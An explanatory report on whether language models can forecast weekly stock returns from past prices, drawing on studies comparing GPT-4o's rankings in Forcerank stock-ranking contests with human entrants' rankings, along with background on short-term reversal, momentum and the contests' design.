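# Can language models forecast stock returns from past prices? Evidence from stock-ranking contests

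## What past returns can reveal about future returns

Stock return forecasting means estimating how much the value of a share will change over a coming period. Some forecasters use company accounts or news, and others use only past prices. In recent years, many investors have begun asking large language models, the systems behind chat products such as ChatGPT, for forecasts. In a 2024 survey by the investment site Motley Fool, two-thirds of generative AI users reported that they had used ChatGPT for help with investment decisions. These models can take a table of past returns or an image of a price chart as input, as well as text. Researchers can therefore test whether a general chat model, given only the table or the chart, can rank a set of stocks by their returns over the next period better than chance.

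*What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* (Chen, Green and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence. The researchers entered OpenAI's GPT-4o in 1,283 weekly contests in which people had ranked ten stocks by expected return. How well any entrant could do depends on how well past returns predict future ones, which finance researchers have been measuring for decades.

A stock's return over a period is its gain or loss, including dividends, as a percentage of the starting price. A share that goes from $50 to $51 in a week and pays no dividend has returned 2%. A forecaster can predict a single series over time, such as next month's return on the S&P 500, or rank several stocks against each other over the same week. Movements shared equally by all the stocks don't affect their ranking. If the whole market drops 5%, a ranking can still be exactly right, and an investor who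 foresaw the drop may still not know which stock would fall least.

### Why there should be little to find

The efficient market hypothesis holds that prices already reflect the available information, and past prices are among the easiest information to get. If one week's best stocks reliably rose again the next week, traders would buy them on Friday and push up their prices until no gain was left.

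Predictable stock returns over long periods don't necessarily show that a market is inefficient, because they may be the reward investors demand for holding risky stocks. *Fads, Martingales, and Market Efficiency* (Lehmann 1988, published in a journal in 1990) argues that risk does not explain predictable returns over short periods, because the value of a company's underlying business and its risk hardly ever change in a foreseeable way within a week. A trader with even a small weekly edge could also spread it over many stocks and repeat it every week. The luck in the individual bets would largely cancel, and the gains would add up to a nearly riskless profit, which competition ought to remove. In an efficient market, then, last week's returns should not help rank stocks by next week's returns. Lehmann tested this and found that last week's returns did help.

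### Short-term reversal

Stocks that did well in the last week or month tend to do slightly worse in the next, a pattern called short-term reversal. Lehmann tested for it using all stocks on the New York and American exchanges from July 1962 to December 1986. Each week he formed a hypothetical portfolio that bought the stocks with below-average returns and sold short those with above-average returns (that is, sold borrowed shares to profit if the price fell). The further a stock's return was from the average, the larger the position. In the following week, the stocks bought gained 0.86% to 1.24% on average, and the stocks sold short lost 0.35% to 0.55%. The combined portfolio made money in each of the 49 half-years in the data.

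The lower figures in those ranges come from a test designed to avoid a distortion in closing prices. A closing price is often either the price at which dealers buy or the slightly higher one at which they sell. A stock that closes at the higher price looks like a winner, and will on average appear to fall afterwards even if nobody's opinion of it has changed. Lehmann therefore ran a second version that ignored the last day of the week when picking winners and losers. The weekly profit fell from 1.79% to 1.21%, so part of the original profit may have come from this distortion, but most of it did not.

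The effect also faded quickly. A portfolio built on returns from two weeks earlier earned 0.50% a week, while one built on returns from four weeks earlier earned 0.11%. The strategy replaced most of its holdings every week, so its profits also depended on trading costs. It remained very profitable at a cost of 0.1% per trade, but the more careful version earned almost nothing at 0.4%, roughly what a discount broker charged private investors.

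Jegadeesh (1990), in *Evidence of Predictable Behavior of Security Returns*, also found that stocks with a high return in one month tended to have a lower return in the next. Returns from further back were positively related to the current month's return, most strongly at a lag of twelve months. Between 1934 and 1987, the tenth of stocks with the highest forecasts based on these relations outperformed the tenth with the lowest by 2.49% a month, after adjustment for ordinary risk.

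Researchers still dispute why reversal happens, and the answer affects which stocks should show it. Lehmann leaned towards overreaction, in which investors bid winners up too far. The other explanation is liquidity. A large seller in a hurry pushes the price down, and whoever buys from that seller profits when the price recovers. If liquidity is the cause, reversal should be weak in big, heavily traded companies, and Da, Huang and Jin (2020) point out in *Extrapolative beliefs in the cross-section* that most of the contest stocks are of that kind. *Short-term Momentum*, a study of US and international stocks, sorted stocks by last month's return and by share turnover, and found that only the thinly traded ones reversed. The heavily traded ones continued in the same direction for another month, most strongly among the largest and most liquid. These monthly results do not settle what happens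 from one week to the next, but they are a reason not to assume that a well-known stock will reverse.

Traders may also have eliminated the pattern by exploiting it. Lehmann knew of firms already selling reversal strategies in the 1980s and expected them to eliminate it. LeCompte, in *Monthly Stock Return Reversal Update*, a digest of a 2011 paper by Chris Stivers and Licheng Sun, describes monthly reversal as largely gone after 1989, but the figures quoted there show only that the gap between losers and winners fell from 3.24% to 1.72% a month.

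### Momentum

Over longer periods the relationship turns positive. Stocks that did well over roughly the past year tend to keep doing well for some months, a pattern called momentum. Jegadeesh and Titman (1993), in *Returns to Buying Winners and Selling Losers*, ranked US stocks by their returns over the past 3, 6, 9 or 12 months, bought the top tenth, sold the bottom tenth short, and held the positions for 3 to 12 months. Between 1965 and 1989, the version with six months of history and six months of holding earned 0.95% a month. The best version used twelve months of history and earned 1.31% a month. A portfolio picked on six months of returns made 9.5% over the next year but lost more than half of that in the two years after. Patterns found by searching old data often disappear in new data, but Jegadeesh and Titman (1999), in *Profitability of Momentum Strategies*, reported that the profits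 had continued through the 1990s.

Short-term reversal and longer-term momentum work against each other. In Jegadeesh and Titman's 1993 study, the strategy based on three months of past returns and a three-month holding period earned 0.32% a month, too little to distinguish from luck. It earned 0.73% a month when they waited a week between measuring past returns and buying, which avoided the days when recent winners tend to fall back. *Short-Term Reversals and Longer-Term Momentum around the World*, by Jegadeesh, Luo and colleagues, describes the overall pattern as short-term reversal that slowly gives way to momentum.

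### What this means for a one-week forecast

Entrants in a stock-ranking contest forecast performance over the next five trading days, knowing the returns up to the Friday before. Da and colleagues note that this is the horizon of short-term reversal and that weekly forecasts have no direct bearing on momentum. GPT-4o also received only twelve weeks of returns, well short of the year over which momentum is usually measured.

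This matters for judging a forecaster who expects trends to continue. Economists call that habit extrapolation, and it is not a mistake in itself, since a forecaster who ranked stocks on their past year and looked six months ahead would have been right to extrapolate a little. Overextrapolation means forecasting that recent returns will continue more than the data justify. To detect it, researchers fit the same equation twice, with the forecast on the left side and then with the return that followed:

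outcome = a + b₀ × (latest week's return) + b₁ × (return the week before) + … + b₁₁ × (return eleven weeks before that latest week)

Each lag coefficient b is the change in the outcome that goes with a one-unit change in a given lagged return (the return from an earlier week). If b₀ is large and positive for the forecasts but zero or negative for the later returns, the forecaster is overextrapolating.

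Chen and colleagues followed the contest stocks from February 2016 to December 2017, and the second equation gives mixed results for them. The coefficient on the latest week's return is slightly positive but statistically indistinguishable from zero. Returns two, three and four weeks old show reversal. If one stock's return three weeks back was ten percentage points higher than another's, its return in the coming week was about 0.4 points lower. But the largest coefficient, on returns seven weeks old, is positive. The sample therefore offers some support for reversal, but none for betting either against last week's winner or on it.

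All of these effects are small compared with the ordinary movement of stock prices. Weekly returns in the contest sample had a standard deviation of 4.25%, so moves of four points either way were routine. Suppose two stocks have independent, normally distributed returns with that standard deviation. If one has an expected advantage of 0.2 points a week, which is about equal to momentum of 1% a month, it will beat the other in 51% of weeks. An advantage as large as Lehmann's 1.79 points would raise that to 62%, but one that large is unlikely among big companies three decades later.

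In the regression, all twelve past returns together account for 1.1% of the variation in the next week's return. When Chen and colleagues replaced returns with ranks within each contest, the share dropped to 0.3%. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.05 between the equation's predictions and the actual ranks, even though the equation was fitted to the same outcomes it was predicting. Rank correlation measures how closely two orderings agree, on a scale from -1 to 1. Random rankings average 0, but a single random ordering of ten stocks will often have a rank correlation of 0.3 or -0.3 with the true order by luck alone. One contest therefore provides almost no evidence about skill. Measuring skill takes hundreds of contests, and even a very good forecaster with only past returns would look mediocre in most of them.

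### How a chat model handles a list of returns

A statistician with this table would estimate the lag coefficients from earlier data and apply them. A chat model instead generates its answer one token at a time, by computing which token is likely to come next. A token is a short piece of text, which may be a word, part of a word or a few digits. Software first splits the prompt into tokens, so a return of -2.31% becomes several of them, and converts each into a long list of numbers for the network to process. Models that accept images commonly treat small patches of the picture in a similar way. This procedure does not guarantee that the model calculates an average or a correlation.

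Models can still do a fair amount with numbers, since their training text contains many numerical relationships. Chen and colleagues note that GPT-4o can approximate the mean and standard deviation of a series when asked. But the same text also contains a lot of human talk about markets, in which a rising stock is "on a run" and a falling one is in trouble. A model asked for a ranking may repeat the conclusions of such talk without calculating anything. It could equally have learned the opposite lesson, since the 1990 articles by Jegadeesh and Lehmann together have more than 6,000 citations. But having the research in the training data does not seem to be enough to prevent bias. According to a summary from Princeton's Bendheim Center for Finance of a talk by Clifton Green, one of Chen's co-authors, models show the familiar investor biases while demonstrably "knowing" the concepts from behavioural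 finance.

Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4o the same numbers labelled as quarterly changes in companies' cash flows. The model put almost the same weights on them, with the most weight again on the most recent figure. The habit evidently does not depend on the word "returns", which complicates the idea that it comes from stock-market talk. It may come from the way people discuss financial figures in general, or from a broader tendency to continue a series in its latest direction. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, because cash flows are financial figures too.

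A language model that writes and runs its own code can compute any statistic exactly, but more accurate arithmetic may not improve its forecasts. The model must still choose which statistic to use and decide whether a high return last week should raise or lower a stock's rank.

### Forecasting from news is a different task

The best-known evidence that chat models can forecast stocks comes from news headlines and does not test whether they can forecast from past prices. In *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?*, Lopez-Lira and Tang (2023) asked GPT-4 whether each of about 159,000 headlines was good or bad news for the company's share price. In the October 2025 version of the study, the headlines run from October 2021, just after the model's training data end, to May 2024. A portfolio that bought on good news and sold short on bad would have gained on 93% of days from overnight headlines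 if it could have traded before the market reacted, which was impossible. Prices then drifted a little further in the same direction, and trading on that drift earned 34 basis points (0.34%) a day before costs. A cost of 20 basis points per round trip wiped out the profit, and the strategy's return relative to its risk fell by about four-fifths between late 2021 and early 2024, as market efficiency would suggest. The skill may also vary by product, since Cheng, Hu and Li (2026) found substantial differences among six leading models in the sentiment they extracted from headlines. GPT-4 saw no past returns in the headline study, and Lopez-Lira and Tang removed headlines that merely reported a stock's rise or fall. The model had to interpret events described in words, which is what language models are built for. Slides by Lopez Lira (2024) list weak handling of numerical data among ChatGPT's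 limitations and add that this was no concern for headlines. The paper also calls it unsurprising that ChatGPT had done no better than simple methods such as linear regression in an earlier test on numerical data.

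## How a stock-ranking contest works and how people ranked

Chen and colleagues compare GPT-4o's rankings with human rankings from Forcerank, a phone app that a New York company called Estimize released in early 2016. Estimize already collected earnings forecasts from the public and sold the data to investors, and it hoped to do the same with stock rankings, Wieczner (2016) reported in *This Company Is Launching a 'FanDuel for Stocks' App*. Hedge funds had once obtained such rankings by surveying Wall Street analysts, until New York's attorney general stopped the practice. In its launch announcement, *Get Involved in the Competition CNBC Dubbed "Fantasy Sports for Stocks"*, Estimize argued that ordinary investors are good at judging which of two stocks will do better, but make mistakes when they must also decide how much to buy and when. By this reasoning, an app that asks only for a ranking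 should capture their skill and avoid those mistakes.

### One contest from start to finish

Each contest listed ten stocks, usually from one industry. In an e-commerce contest in June 2016, for example, entrants saw ten company names in random order and dragged them into a ranking, from the stock they expected to gain most over the coming week to the one they expected to gain least. Entries closed when the market opened at 9:30 a.m. on Monday, and the contest ran until the market closed at 4:00 p.m. on Friday. People could enter as early as the Thursday before, so some ranked the stocks before that week's returns were complete. Chen and colleagues left out entrants who had not seen those returns, while Da and colleagues used all entries.

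After the Friday close, the app compared each stock's submitted place with its actual place. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, described the scoring in *In the Matter of Forcerank LLC* (2016). An exact match earned 100 points, a miss by one place earned 50, and the award fell to zero for a miss by nine places. If an entrant put Amazon first and Netflix second, and Netflix then returned 6% and Amazon 5%, ahead of the other eight, each pick missed by one place and earned 50 points. The score would have been the same if all ten stocks had fallen but finished in that order. Da and colleagues report that accurate picks for the top and bottom places earned extra points. Someone who ordered the stocks at random would, on average, place one exactly and miss 1.8 others by one place. Without the extra points, those picks would earn about 190 of a possible 1,000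 points.

Forcerank hid other people's rankings and the running average because forecasters who can see each other's answers may copy them, and an average of copied answers reveals little about what people independently believe. The random starting order also helped, because if everyone had started from the same list, people who left some stocks in place would have pulled the average towards that list.

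A winner-take-all contest tempts entrants to do the opposite and submit an unusual ranking. An entrant who expects many others to submit the obvious ranking cannot beat them by submitting it too, and may do better by gambling. Da and colleagues call this "anti-herding" in a 2018 draft of their study. Forcerank awarded points only for an entrant's own accuracy, and its leaderboard added up points from the past 13 weeks, so a single lucky gamble counted for little and repeated gambles would usually lower an entrant's total. The early cash prizes discouraged gambling less, because they went to the top half of entrants in some contests and to roughly the top fifth in others.

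The scoring still did not perfectly reward people for ranking stocks by expected return. Points fell steeply with distance from the actual rank, and a volatile stock is more likely than a steady one to finish first or last. An entrant who cared only about points might therefore put volatile stocks at the two ends of the list without any view on whether they would rise or fall. That would add noise to the rankings, but it would not by itself put last week's winners at the top.

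### Cash prizes and the SEC

For its first four months, Forcerank ran contests for money. Wieczner reported entry fees of $5 to $100 and a planned top prize of $4,000, but the business stayed very small. By early June 2016 the company had run about 240 paid contests, generally with $5 fees, and about 337 people had put money into accounts. According to the SEC, they paid $16,885 in fees and won $15,196 in prizes. The company kept the remaining 10% of the fees.

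The SEC decided that each entry was a security-based swap, a contract whose payout depends on the value of a security such as a share. Under the Dodd-Frank Act, a company may offer such contracts to the general public only if it registers the offer and sells them through a national exchange, and Forcerank had done neither. It ended the prizes in June after meeting SEC staff, and refunded players' deposits. In October it agreed to pay a $50,000 penalty without admitting or denying the findings, as the SEC announced in *Company to Pay Penalty for Stock Picking Game* (2016). The penalty was about thirty times what Forcerank had kept in fees.

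The contests continued without cash prizes until April 2018. Da and colleagues described the closure as temporary and thought the lack of prizes might explain why participation had grown slowly. Chen and colleagues also link the loss of prizes to falling interest, and write that Forcerank shut down in 2018. Ending the prizes could have affected the rankings, since people may think harder when money is at stake. Da and colleagues compared entries from before and after June 2016 and found a strong tendency to extrapolate in both periods. But a $5 fee is a weak incentive, so the comparison can't show how people would rank stocks with large sums at risk.

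### Who entered

Da and colleagues studied 1,396 contests held between February 2016 and December 2017, with 1,045 participants and 293 stocks. Of these, 1,318 covered a single industry, most often business software, biotech or social media. The other 78 covered the most heavily shorted stocks. The average company was worth $56.6 billion and the median $15.4 billion, and many were household names.

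Few people entered each contest. Da and colleagues count 12,798 entries, or about nine per contest, but they also report an average of 18.85 contests per person, which would imply about fourteen entries per contest. An average of nine rankings is noisy. If nine people ordered ten stocks at random, a stock's average rank would typically land about one place above or below the middle. This noise makes the average a rough measure of what investors in general believed, but it does not create a false link with past returns.

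A few people also supplied much of the data. Half of the participants entered three contests or fewer, while the most active 1%, about ten people, each entered 355 or more. Those ten account for at least a sixth of all entries on either count. The contests therefore contain far fewer independent opinions than entries.

### How past returns moved the rankings

To measure how past returns influenced the rankings, Da and colleagues used the equation from the previous section with each stock's consensus score as the outcome. The consensus score is the average rank that a contest's participants gave the stock, where 10 means the highest expected return and 1 the lowest. The lag coefficient was 11.21 for the latest week's return and 3.30 for the week before. Returns enter the equation as fractions (10% is 0.10), so if one stock had returned ten percentage points more than another in the latest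 week, people ranked it 1.1 places higher on average. For the same gap one week earlier, the difference was a third of a place. The other ten coefficients were all positive, between 0.65 and 3.15.

People thus expected recent winners to keep winning, and gave the most weight to the most recent week. Da and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to the weights and estimated that a return from four weeks before the latest one counts only 9% as much. When they estimated each week's weight separately, after subtracting the contest's average return, the figure was about 22%, so older returns mattered somewhat more than the curve suggests.

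All twelve returns together explain only 4.2% of the variation in consensus scores, or 9.9% when each stock's past returns are replaced by its past ranks within the contest. Either way, most of the variation came from something else, such as opinions about the companies or noise.

The regression alone cannot show that people were looking at returns. Good news tends to raise both a company's share price and people's opinion of the company, so someone who read the news but never checked the price would produce a similar pattern. Da and colleagues therefore added the tone of news coverage, changes in analysts' earnings forecasts and a standard measure of risk to the equation, and the pattern barely changed. They also asked 20 Caltech undergraduates who had entered contests in early 2018 how they chose their rankings. The students typically mentioned performance over the last week or month, which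 is consistent with the regression, though the sample is small.

### Gains faded faster than losses

Bad returns affected people's rankings for much longer than good returns did. Da and colleagues counted a return as bad if it was below the contest average, so a stock that rose less than its rivals could have a bad return. Over twelve weeks, below-average returns carried about four times as much total weight as above-average ones.

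Almost all of that difference comes from the older weeks. The estimates imply that beating the contest average by ten points in the latest week raised a stock's score by about 1.7 places, while trailing it by ten points lowered the score by about 1.6. One week earlier, beating the average by ten points raised the score by only about 0.1 places, but trailing it by ten points still lowered the score by 1.3. Trailing the average four weeks before the latest week had 45% of the effect of trailing it in the latest week.

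Da and colleagues attribute this to salience, meaning that striking information gets more attention and stays in people's minds. As further evidence, they compared weeks when a stock got a lot of news coverage for the size of its price move with weeks when it got little. Returns from the heavily covered weeks had almost twice as much total weight and influenced rankings for longer.

### Professionals, regular players and real trades

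Financial professionals extrapolated less than other participants. The estimates from Da and colleagues imply that an extra ten percentage points of return in the latest week raised a stock's score by about 0.6 places among professionals and 1.5 among others. Professionals also looked further back. The weight they gave a return took more than two months to fall by 90%, compared with about one month for the others. But only 244 people reported a background. Of these, 72 called themselves financial professionals, and 124 of the other 172 were students, so the comparison may reflect differences between finance workers and students more than differences between professional and private investors.

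Da and colleagues examined the 35 most active regular players individually and found that almost all of them extrapolated. Only one clearly did the opposite and ranked recent losers higher. The players extrapolated no less as they gained experience, even though they could check their scores every week. Returns are so noisy that a player could go many weeks without noticing that the approach was failing.

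People might rank stocks differently in a game than they would with their own savings. To check, Da and colleagues used records from a large discount broker covering 1991 to 1996. They selected customers who typically held a stock for less than ten days, to match the one-week horizon of the contests. They tested whether past returns predicted the weeks in which at least one of these customers bought a given stock for the first time in the data. The twelve coefficients on past returns were smaller for older returns, and declined in almost the same proportions as in the contests.

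The match makes it unlikely that the app's design produced the pattern. But first purchases are an imperfect measure of beliefs, since some people buy a stock that has just jumped simply because it caught their attention. Contest entrants had to rank all ten stocks, including ones they would otherwise have ignored, so attention explains less of their behaviour.

*Extrapolators and Contrarians*, by Andersen, Dimmock and colleagues, compares people's forecasting habits in laboratory experiments with records of the same people's stock trades. On average the participants extrapolated, and extrapolators tended to buy past winners. A large minority were contrarians, who tended to buy past losers. Contrarians were much rarer among Forcerank's most active players, which suggests that those players may not be typical investors.

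### How the human rankings fared

People's rankings did worse than chance. Da and colleagues compared consensus scores with the following week's returns using a Fama-MacBeth regression, which estimates the relation separately in each period and then averages the results. A stock ranked one place higher returned 0.0246 percentage points less per day, or about 0.12 points less over the five-day week. The estimate is 2.75 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to luck.

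An investor could in principle have profited by doing the opposite of what the crowd recommended. Each week, Da and colleagues sorted the stocks into five groups by consensus score, bought the group with the lowest scores and sold short the group with the highest. The lowest-scored stocks gained 15.5 basis points a day and the highest-scored gained 7.4, so the strategy earned 8.1 basis points a day. After adjustment for seven common sources of stock returns, including momentum and short-term reversal, it earned 7.1 basis points a day, or about 18% a year.

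The researchers estimated that trading costs would have taken about 1.7 basis points a day. That covers the gap between buying and selling prices but not the fee for borrowing shares to sell short, which can be high for heavily shorted stocks. The risk-adjusted profit was 2.14 times its standard error, which is moderate evidence. The test covers about 100 weeks of a mostly rising market. Contests held in the same week add less evidence than independent contests would, because they overlap in stocks and share the same market news.

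An earlier test had a similar result. *Market neutral strategy with crowdsourced stock rankings from Forcerank*, a post on the trading-strategy site Quantopian, reported that betting against the rankings worked best between February and October 2016. Those months fall within the period Da and colleagues studied, so the post is not independent confirmation.

Before the launch, Estimize's chief executive, Leigh Drogen, told Wieczner that Forcerank was clearly a game of skill, because some players had scored high repeatedly during a six-week trial. Six weeks is too short to separate skill from luck in stock rankings. But the later results are averages across all entrants, so they don't rule out that a few people could rank stocks well.

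### Why the rankings pointed the wrong way

Overextrapolation explains part of the failure. Da and colleagues split each consensus score into a part explained by past returns and a remainder. Higher values of both parts predicted lower returns, although the evidence for the remainder was weaker in the simplest test. People were apparently also too optimistic about some stocks for reasons unrelated to recent performance, so someone who copied only the crowd's use of past returns would reproduce only some of its errors.

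Da and colleagues assume that many other investors think like the app's users and push up the prices of recent winners, which later fall back. They don't claim that the users, who numbered about a thousand, moved the prices of companies worth tens of billions of dollars. If the assumption is right, the rankings should fail most badly for stocks that private investors dominate, and the data support this. Among stocks with below-average ownership by institutions such as pension funds, a consensus score one place higher went with a return 0.040 points lower per day. Among the rest, the difference was 0.013 points and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

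Ordinary short-term reversal is the main competing explanation, but it was weak among the contest stocks. A portfolio that bought last week's losers and sold short its winners earned 3.7 basis points a day, too little to distinguish from zero.

To test whether the result held beyond these companies and these two years, Da and colleagues applied the crowd's weights on past returns to stocks outside the contests from April 2001 to December 2017. Betting against the resulting scores was only slightly more profitable than a plain reversal strategy, which bets against last week's return alone. Among the largest fifth of companies, it earned 6.7 basis points a day after risk adjustment, compared with 6.1 for plain reversal. The profit rose to 12.1 basis points when the scores also reflected the crowd's longer memory for losses.

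## How GPT-4o ranked the same stocks

Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4o one table for each of the 1,283 contests. Each table had ten rows, one per stock, and twelve columns, one per week of past returns. The researchers replaced the company names with neutral labels, which made it harder for the model to draw on what it had learned about a particular company. The people who had entered the same contests knew the names.

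The researchers told GPT-4o that the numbers were returns for ten stocks over twelve consecutive weeks. They asked it to rank the stocks by their return in the next week and to give its confidence as a probability from 0 to 1. They did not mention a contest, a scoring rule or an industry, or hint at whether returns tend to continue or reverse. The model had to number the best stock 1 and the worst 10. The researchers then flipped the scale so that 10 meant the highest expected return, as in the human scores.

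Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4o each table in a new session with the same settings because ChatGPT can adapt its answers to a user's earlier conversations. They warn that someone who often discusses finance research with it may get more scholarly forecasts than a casual user. *ChatGPT's Stock Return Biases*, Markus' Academy's summary of Green's talk, gives the same reason for the separate sessions. New sessions also kept one contest from influencing the next. The study does not report how much a ranking changed when the model received the same table twice.

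GPT-4o's confidence averaged 0.73, but the meaning of that number is unclear because the prompt never said which event it should refer to. It can't be the chance of ranking all ten stocks correctly, since they can finish in 3,628,800 different orders. It might be the chance of putting any two stocks in the right order, but random guessing would then give 0.50, and past returns could justify only slightly more. Chen and colleagues found no sign that adjusting for the model's confidence made its forecasts more accurate.

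The core figures have stayed the same since Chen and colleagues' September 2024 draft, although its introduction gave the number of contests as 1,379. In February 2025 they described further tests, including contests from after the model's release. The December 2025 version also includes two checks missing from the first draft, one with the returns relabelled as cash flows and one with company data added.

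### How much each week counted

Chen and colleagues estimated the lag equation from the first section twice, once with GPT-4o's rank as the outcome and once with the human score. The coefficient on the latest week's return was 38.84 for GPT-4o and 12.62 for people. A return one percentage point higher that week was therefore associated with a rank 0.39 places higher from GPT-4o and 0.13 places higher from people.

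Older returns counted for much less. For the week before the latest one, the coefficients were 2.94 for the model and 2.31 for people. The human coefficients stayed close to 2 for several weeks before that, while most of the model's were smaller and some were indistinguishable from zero. The latest week's coefficient made up 74% of the model's total and 41% of the human total.

This difference can change which stock ranks higher. Suppose one stock gained 2% a week for eleven weeks and then lost 1%, while another lost 2% a week for eleven weeks and then gained 3%. Overall, the first is up about 23% and the second is down about 18%. The model's estimated weights place the second stock about one place higher, while the human weights place the first about a fifth of a place higher. Economists call both patterns "extrapolation", but in this example the model's weights rank a stock higher because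 of one good week, even though it had fallen for the previous eleven.

Past returns also explained 35.3% of the variation in GPT-4o's ranks, compared with 4.3% of the variation in the human scores. This is unsurprising, since the model had no other information, while people could also consider news, earnings forecasts, their opinion of a company's products, or a tip from a friend.

The same difference in information makes it harder to compare 38.84 with 12.62. A ranking of ten stocks uses each place once, so its total spread is fixed. If news determines part of the order, past returns can determine less of it, and their coefficients shrink. People given only the same anonymous table might therefore extrapolate more than a third as strongly as GPT-4o. It is fairer to compare how people and GPT-4o divide weight between recent and older weeks, because outside information should shrink all the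 coefficients to some extent.

The two sets of ranks do at least seem to be on the same scale. Chen and colleagues describe the human score as an average over participants, about twelve per contest. Averages of a dozen differing rankings would bunch towards the middle, but the human scores have a standard deviation of 2.86, almost exactly that of a plain ranking from 1 to 10. So the researchers probably converted the averages back into ranks.

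### Copying last week's order

An equation in percentage returns describes a ranking poorly. If all ten stocks rise by 5%, every return goes up, but the ranks cannot all go up. A return two points above the contest average may also rank first in a quiet week but only fourth in a volatile one. Chen and colleagues therefore estimated two more versions of the equation. One uses each stock's return minus the contest average, which removes movements shared by all ten stocks. The other replaces each past return with its rank within the contest.

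| Form of the past returns | Latest-week coefficient, GPT-4o | Latest-week coefficient, people | Variation explained, GPT-4o | Variation explained, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw returns | 38.84 | 12.62 | 35.3% | 4.3% |
| Returns minus contest average | 62.52 | 20.17 | 56.6% | 7.0% |
| Ranks within the contest | 0.91 | 0.30 | 83.6% | 10.2% |

In the last version, GPT-4o came close to simply sorting the stocks by last week's return, which would give a coefficient of 1 on the latest week and 0 on all the others. A stock that finished one place higher last week ranked 0.91 places higher in the model's forecast. The next largest coefficient was 0.07, for the week before, and none of the remaining ten was above 0.02.

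The table below uses an invented contest to show how little the older weeks could change the ranking. Stock A had the best return in the latest week but the worst in the week before, and stock J had the reverse. All ten stocks had average ranks in the ten weeks before that. The last column is calculated from the estimated coefficients.

| Stock | Latest week's return | Rank on that return | Rank the week before | Predicted GPT-4o rank |
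|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +6.0% | 10 | 1 | 9.3 |
| B | +3.5% | 9 | 4 | 8.6 |
| C | +2.4% | 8 | 7 | 7.9 |
| D | +1.8% | 7 | 9 | 7.1 |
| E | +1.1% | 6 | 3 | 5.8 |
| F | +0.6% | 5 | 6 | 5.1 |
| G | -0.2% | 4 | 8 | 4.3 |
| H | -1.0% | 3 | 5 | 3.2 |
| I | -2.3% | 2 | 2 | 2.1 |
| J | -5.0% | 1 | 10 | 1.7 |

The predicted order is the same as the order in the latest week. Different results in the week before could not have changed it, because moving from worst to best in that week changes a stock's predicted rank by only 9 × 0.07 = 0.63 places, less than the 0.91 places between two neighbours in the latest week. Older returns could reverse a pair of neighbours only if several weeks favoured the lower-ranked stock. With the human coefficients, stocks A and J would be only 2.3 places apart, compared with 7.6 for the model, so other reasons to prefer one of them could matter much more.

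GPT-4o's actual ranks typically differed from such predictions by a little over one place. Some of these differences may be sorting mistakes, and others may reflect information that ranks omit, such as the size of the gaps between returns. The published results don't separate the two.

### Why the model agreed with people

GPT-4o's ranks had a correlation of 0.28 with the human ones, so a stock that people ranked one place higher was on average 0.28 places higher in GPT-4o's ranking. Some of this agreement must come from the past returns that both could see. To test this, Chen and colleagues fitted a linear equation that predicted GPT-4o's rank from both the human rank and the twelve past returns. The slope on the human rank fell from 0.28 to 0.17 but stayed well above zero. They took this as a sign that people and GPT-4o both use past returns in ways that a linear equation misses.

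Their other estimates suggest that the missing part is the order of the returns. The slope on the human rank fell to 0.10 when they subtracted the contest average from each return, and to 0.00 when they used the ranks of the returns instead. So among stocks with the same past ranks, knowing which ones people preferred did not help predict which ones the model would prefer. The slope of 0.17 is therefore weak evidence that people and the model share a subtler way of reading returns, and no evidence that they share knowledge about the companies.

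A rough calculation leads to the same conclusion. People's ranks moved by 0.30 places for each place in last week's order, and the model's moved by 0.91. If the two rankings were related only through last week's order, their correlation would be about 0.30 × 0.91, or 0.27, which is almost all of the observed 0.28.

### Recency in two numbers

Twelve separate coefficients are awkward to compare, so Chen and colleagues also fitted a formula in which the weights shrink by a constant factor with each week into the past:

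expected rank = 5.5 + λ₁ × (w₀ × latest week's return + w₁ × return the week before + …)

The starting value, 5.5, is the middle of a ranking from 1 to 10. The weight on the return from s weeks before the latest one is wₛ = λ₂ˢ ÷ (1 + λ₂ + λ₂² + …), which makes the weights add up to 1. λ₁ measures how strongly the forecast responds to past returns overall, and λ₂ measures how much of a return's influence remains after each additional week. If λ₂ is near 0, almost all the weight is on the latest week, and if it is near 1, all the weeks count about equally.

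For GPT-4o, λ₁ was 40.72 and λ₂ was 0.07, which puts 93% of the weight on the latest week and 6.5% on the week before. For people, λ₁ was 16.98 and λ₂ was 0.28, which puts 72% and 20% on those two weeks. The degree of extrapolation, defined as λ₁ × (1 − λ₂), was 38.03 for GPT-4o and 12.19 for people.

The formula makes these two figures close to the latest-week coefficients of 38.84 and 12.62. When the weights shrink by a constant factor, the latest week's share is approximately 1 − λ₂, so multiplying it by λ₁ gives approximately that week's weight. The index is therefore a more compact form of the earlier result and adds little new evidence.

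The formula also fits people less well than it fits the model. It forces the weights to fade smoothly, but the human weights dropped once and then stayed almost level for weeks. As a result, the formula gives the eleven older weeks 28% of the human weight, while the separate coefficients give them 59%. Da and colleagues, who fitted a similar curve to all entrants, found that a return four weeks older than the latest one still counted 9% as much. With a λ₂ of 0.28, it would count less than 1% as much. Part of the difference may arise because Chen and colleagues left out entrants who had not yet seen the latest week's returns and so could give that week less weight.

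### Gains and losses

Chen and colleagues also estimated separate coefficients for positive and negative returns. They confirmed Da and colleagues' finding that losses affected people's rankings for longer than gains did. Losses also had a larger effect in the latest week, when a 5% loss lowered the rank people gave a stock by about 0.8 places and a 5% gain raised it by about 0.5.

GPT-4o weighted gains and losses more equally than people did, and for the latest week it gave slightly more weight to gains. A 5% gain that week raised a stock's rank by 2.1 places, and a 5% loss lowered it by 1.8. For the older weeks, it gave more weight to losses, which is a little closer to how people ranked the stocks. The coefficients on losses from those weeks add up to about 18, and those on gains to about 10.

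This asymmetry matters much less for GPT-4o than for people. Allowing gains and losses to have different effects raised the share of variation explained from 4.3% to 7.3% for people, but only from 35.3% to 35.6% for GPT-4o. The small difference between the effects of recent gains and losses may not mean that the model treats them differently. A model that copies last week's order can't rank a stock below last place, however much the stock lost, so a few very large losses in the sample would make each point of loss appear to matter less than each point of gain.

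### Cash flows, company data and longer tables

In the cash-flow test, which presented the same returns as quarterly changes in cash flow, the coefficient on the latest figure was 39.49, compared with 38.84 originally. A careful analyst might have treated the two tasks differently, for example by considering the same quarter a year earlier, which can be informative because many businesses are seasonal. The coefficient on that quarter was only 1.87.

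The relabelled rankings also agreed with the human stock rankings, and the slope was again 0.28, even though GPT-4o was now ranking supposed cash flows while people had ranked shares in companies they knew. This makes it even less likely that the original agreement came from similar ideas about the stock market.

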